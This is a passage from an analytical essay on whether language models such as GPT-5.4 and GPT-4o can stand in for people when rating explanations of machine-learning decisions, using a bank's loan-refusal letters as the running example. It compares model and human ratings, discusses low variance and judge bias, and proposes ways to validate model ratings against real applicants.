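| Task adequacy | Is there enough information to judge the prediction? | 4.09 | SHAP |
| Trust calibration | Does it help the user trust the system the right amount? | 3.77 | Permutation importance |
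| Transparency | How clearly does it reveal the system's inner workings? | 3.03 | SHAP |
| Actionability | How much does it help with the next step? | 2.89 | DiCE |

The faithfulness ratings are doubtful because GPT-5.4, like a loan applicant, could not check faithfulness from the text. For SHAP and LIME, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared these ratings with a computed test that removes inputs in order of their claimed importance and measures how much the output changes. The correlation was −0.13. The ratings correlated more strongly, at 0.66 to 0.75, with measures of how stable the explanations were. The researchers acknowledge that this may partly reflect a general difference between the two methods, since SHAP was generally more stable and rated higher. GPT-5.4 may also have been responding to SHAP's reputation, because the prompt named the method.

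### Agreement with 48 people

Forty-eight people recruited through Prolific rated six explanations of one phone-company case on the same dimensions. The main comparison used the four explanations without charts, two from SHAP and two from DiCE. With eight dimensions, this gave 32 average ratings from the people and 32 from GPT-5.4, and the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.69.

That figure combines agreement about which dimensions score higher with agreement about which explanations are better. GPT-5.4's average ratings range from 2.89 for actionability to 5.70 for clarity, so anyone who also finds explanations clearer than they are actionable will partly agree with it, whichever explanation they prefer. A bank choosing between letters needs agreement about which explanation is better on a given dimension. The correlation within each dimension was 1.00 for simplicity and transparency,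 0.80 for faithfulness, 0.39 for clarity, 0.20 for trust calibration and −0.89 for actionability. With only four explanations, these values are very uncertain. Even the 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.70 to nearly 1.

Still, the reversed order for actionability is concerning, because a refused applicant most wants to know what to do next. GPT-5.4 generally rated DiCE the most actionable method. But in one DiCE explanation printed in the paper, the prediction would change if, among other things, the customer's total charges rose from about 221 to 8,285. People may well have seen that nobody could act on such advice.

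The four roles had a large effect on the ratings. As an end user, GPT-5.4 rated simplicity 1.84 points lower than as a developer. That could reflect a real difference between the two groups, or it could come from the prompt, which told the "end user" that they had no technical background and just wanted a clear, simple explanation. The researchers averaged the ratings over all four roles before comparing them with people's, so they did not test whether real managers or end users rate explanations the way the model does in those roles.

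### What agreement has to mean

Suppose applicants and two language models rate four letters from 1 to 5.

| Letter | Applicants | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Average | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Model A's average rating matches the applicants' exactly, and its ratings are off by 0.7 points per letter, compared with 1.0 for Model B. But its rank correlation with the applicants' ratings is −0.8, and a bank that relied on it would send the letter that applicants like least. Model B's ratings are too high, but they rank all four letters correctly.

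In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers that can still show which of two rooms is warmer. The model ranks two explanations in the same order as people do if its errors on them differ by less than people's ratings do. Model B overrates letter 1 by 0.7 and letter 2 by 0.9, so its errors differ by 0.2. The applicants' ratings differ by 0.4, so the order stays the same. If their ratings had differed by only 0.1, the same difference in errors could have reversed the order.

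A correct ranking is enough to choose a letter, but estimating how many applicants a letter leaves dissatisfied also requires the right spread of ratings. If ratings average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 1, about 27% of applicants rate the letter below the neutral 3. With the same average and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 0.1% do.

A language model's answers can easily vary too little. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, had 38 people classify irises with a LIME explanation, with similar examples or with no explanation, and rate five statements derived from Hoffman's satisfaction scale. They also collected 38 sets of answers from GPT-4o. The F statistic, which compares the differences between conditions with the variation within them, was between 21 and 30 for people and between 5,036 and 6,071 for GPT-4o. Even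 if GPT-4o's averages had been as far apart as a five-point scale allows, an F that large would mean a standard deviation within conditions of at most 0.2 points. GPT-4o's 38 sets of answers were therefore more like repeated answers from one respondent than answers from 38 different people.

This also makes significance tests misleading. People rated LIME and the similar examples about equally on all five statements, but the difference between GPT-4o's ratings of the two was highly significant on every statement. Yet GPT-4o's average ratings of LIME did not differ significantly from people's on any statement.

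Reproducing the factor structure is harder still, because the model's answers to different items must vary together the way people's do. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's ratings of clarity, simplicity and interpretability were strongly correlated, and concluded that the eight dimensions were related but distinct. They did not compare these correlations with people's. Differences between the four roles the model was prompted to play also explain much of the correlation. The published averages and standard deviations imply that these differences alone would make simplicity and interpretability correlate at about 0.55, even if the two ratings were unrelated within each role. The factors found in such data would therefore partly reflect differences between the prompts.

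### Replaying human studies

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated an experiment by Celar and Byrne with seven language models in place of people. The original participants saw causal or counterfactual explanations of a system's output on a familiar question (whether someone was over the drink-driving limit) or an unfamiliar one (whether a chemical was safe). They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the system's output and stated how confident they were.

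The two best models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. All seven models did best on the predictions and worst on confidence, which is self-reported, like most questionnaire items. The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so this pattern matters more than the exact score.

Kenny and colleagues adapted five human studies for 14 newer models and compared how people and models ranked the explanations.

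| Purpose of the explanations | Outcome | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a film | Stated likelihood of seeing it | 0.76 |
| Teaching a rule | Correct answers afterwards | 0.71 |
| Helping people use AI advice | Correct decisions | 0.67 |
| Improving a diabetes classifier | Gain in the classifier's accuracy | 0.57 |
| Getting a refused loan approved | Willingness to make the changes | 0.51 |

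The loan figure shows only that models, like people, were less willing to make bigger changes. It does not compare their ratings of the same plans, because the original materials were unavailable. The three studies in the middle rows each compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three conditions correlates positively with the human ordering half the time. The film study had six conditions, which makes it the strongest evidence that models can reproduce people's ratings, but it used a single question, so it cannot show how several items relate.

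Models reproduced large differences in human ratings more often than small ones. Across 26 comparisons, the size of the difference correlated at 0.54 with the share of models that got the order right. Models are therefore least dependable when two explanations have similar ratings, which is when a bank would most need help choosing.

More capable models were not clearly better stand-ins for people. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation (0.88), ahead of GPT-5.5 (0.71) and Claude 4.8 Opus (0.61), although the confidence intervals overlap. Greater ability can even be a drawback. In a second version of the advice study, the models had to identify people's professions from short biographies. They did so well unaided that explanations could barely improve their performance, and the main results exclude this version.

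### Whose understanding does the answer describe?

When an applicant agrees with the statement "I understood the letter", the answer is direct evidence of the applicant's reaction, even if a test would show that the applicant was wrong. The same answer from a language model does not report any applicant's reaction. The model also has background knowledge that many applicants lack, so it may give a high rating to a letter that would confuse half the people who receive it, such as one that mentions a "debt-to-income ratio" without defining it.

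The iris study shows that a language model's ratings of usefulness can fail to reflect whether an explanation helped it. GPT-4o rated the statement "This explanation is useful to assist me with decision-making" much lower when there was no explanation, but its accuracy, unlike people's, did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

A defender of simulated respondents can accept all this and still treat the model's answer as a forecast. A model can predict that applicants will be confused without being confused itself, just as the bank's system can predict who will repay a loan without having borrowed money. On this view, the bank should judge the forecast by comparing it with real applicants' answers.

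I find nothing wrong with this argument in principle, but it makes validation essential.

Domnich and colleagues trained language models to predict the average ratings from their survey, sorted into low, medium and high. Without training, the best model put 63% of the ratings in the right category, compared with 33% for guessing. With training, the best result was 85%, but that model had already seen people's ratings of the same explanations for other qualities. On six new explanations, the best model reached 81%. For trust, meaning the belief that the suggested changes would work, it was right only half the time, both before and after training.

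The researchers also trained a model separately on each of four people's answers. Its predictions matched the answers of three of them about 90% of the time, but those of the fourth only 66%. A model that predicts the average well can still be wrong about particular people, and one validated on paid survey participants may be wrong about refused applicants, who have more at stake. Measurement invariance also matters, because an item may work differently for the model than for the people it replaces.

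### Bias in the judge

The choice of model also affects the ratings. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues repeated their text-only ratings with two other models and describe the patterns as broadly similar. For interpretability, however, GPT-5.4's ratings correlated at 0.67 with those of Claude Opus 4.7 but only 0.18 with those of Mistral Small 4, and the Claude and Mistral ratings correlated at −0.02. A bank that uses a model to compare explanations could therefore get a different top-rated explanation by switching models.

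A model might also rate text like its own more highly, which would matter to a bank that used a language model both to write its letters and to rate them. XAI-Arena could not have revealed this bias because its explanations came from conventional XAI software. The bank could check for it by asking both applicants and the model to rate letters written by people and by AI, then seeing whether the model overrates the AI-written ones.

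A language model can be useful for screening even if its ratings match people's only imperfectly. Suppose its ratings of a hundred letters correlate at 0.7 with applicants' ratings, and both are normally distributed. On average, applicants would rate the model's highest-rated letter about 1.8 standard deviations above the average letter. Asking applicants to rate five random letters and choosing the best would gain about 1.2 standard deviations, even if their ratings were perfectly reliable. If the correlation were 0.2, using the model would gain only 0.5, and the small human study would be the better choice.

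This calculation assumes that the correlation also holds among the top letters. It may not if the bank keeps rewriting them to raise the model's score, a form of gaming that Domnich and colleagues warn about. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models in place of people to test whether explanations help predict a system's output, treats the results as an approximation and a reason to invest in human studies. The bank could run its own human study by asking applicants to rate the ten letters the model scored highest, mixed with ten random ones. If applicants rated both groups about equally, the model's scores would be no use for choosing a letter.
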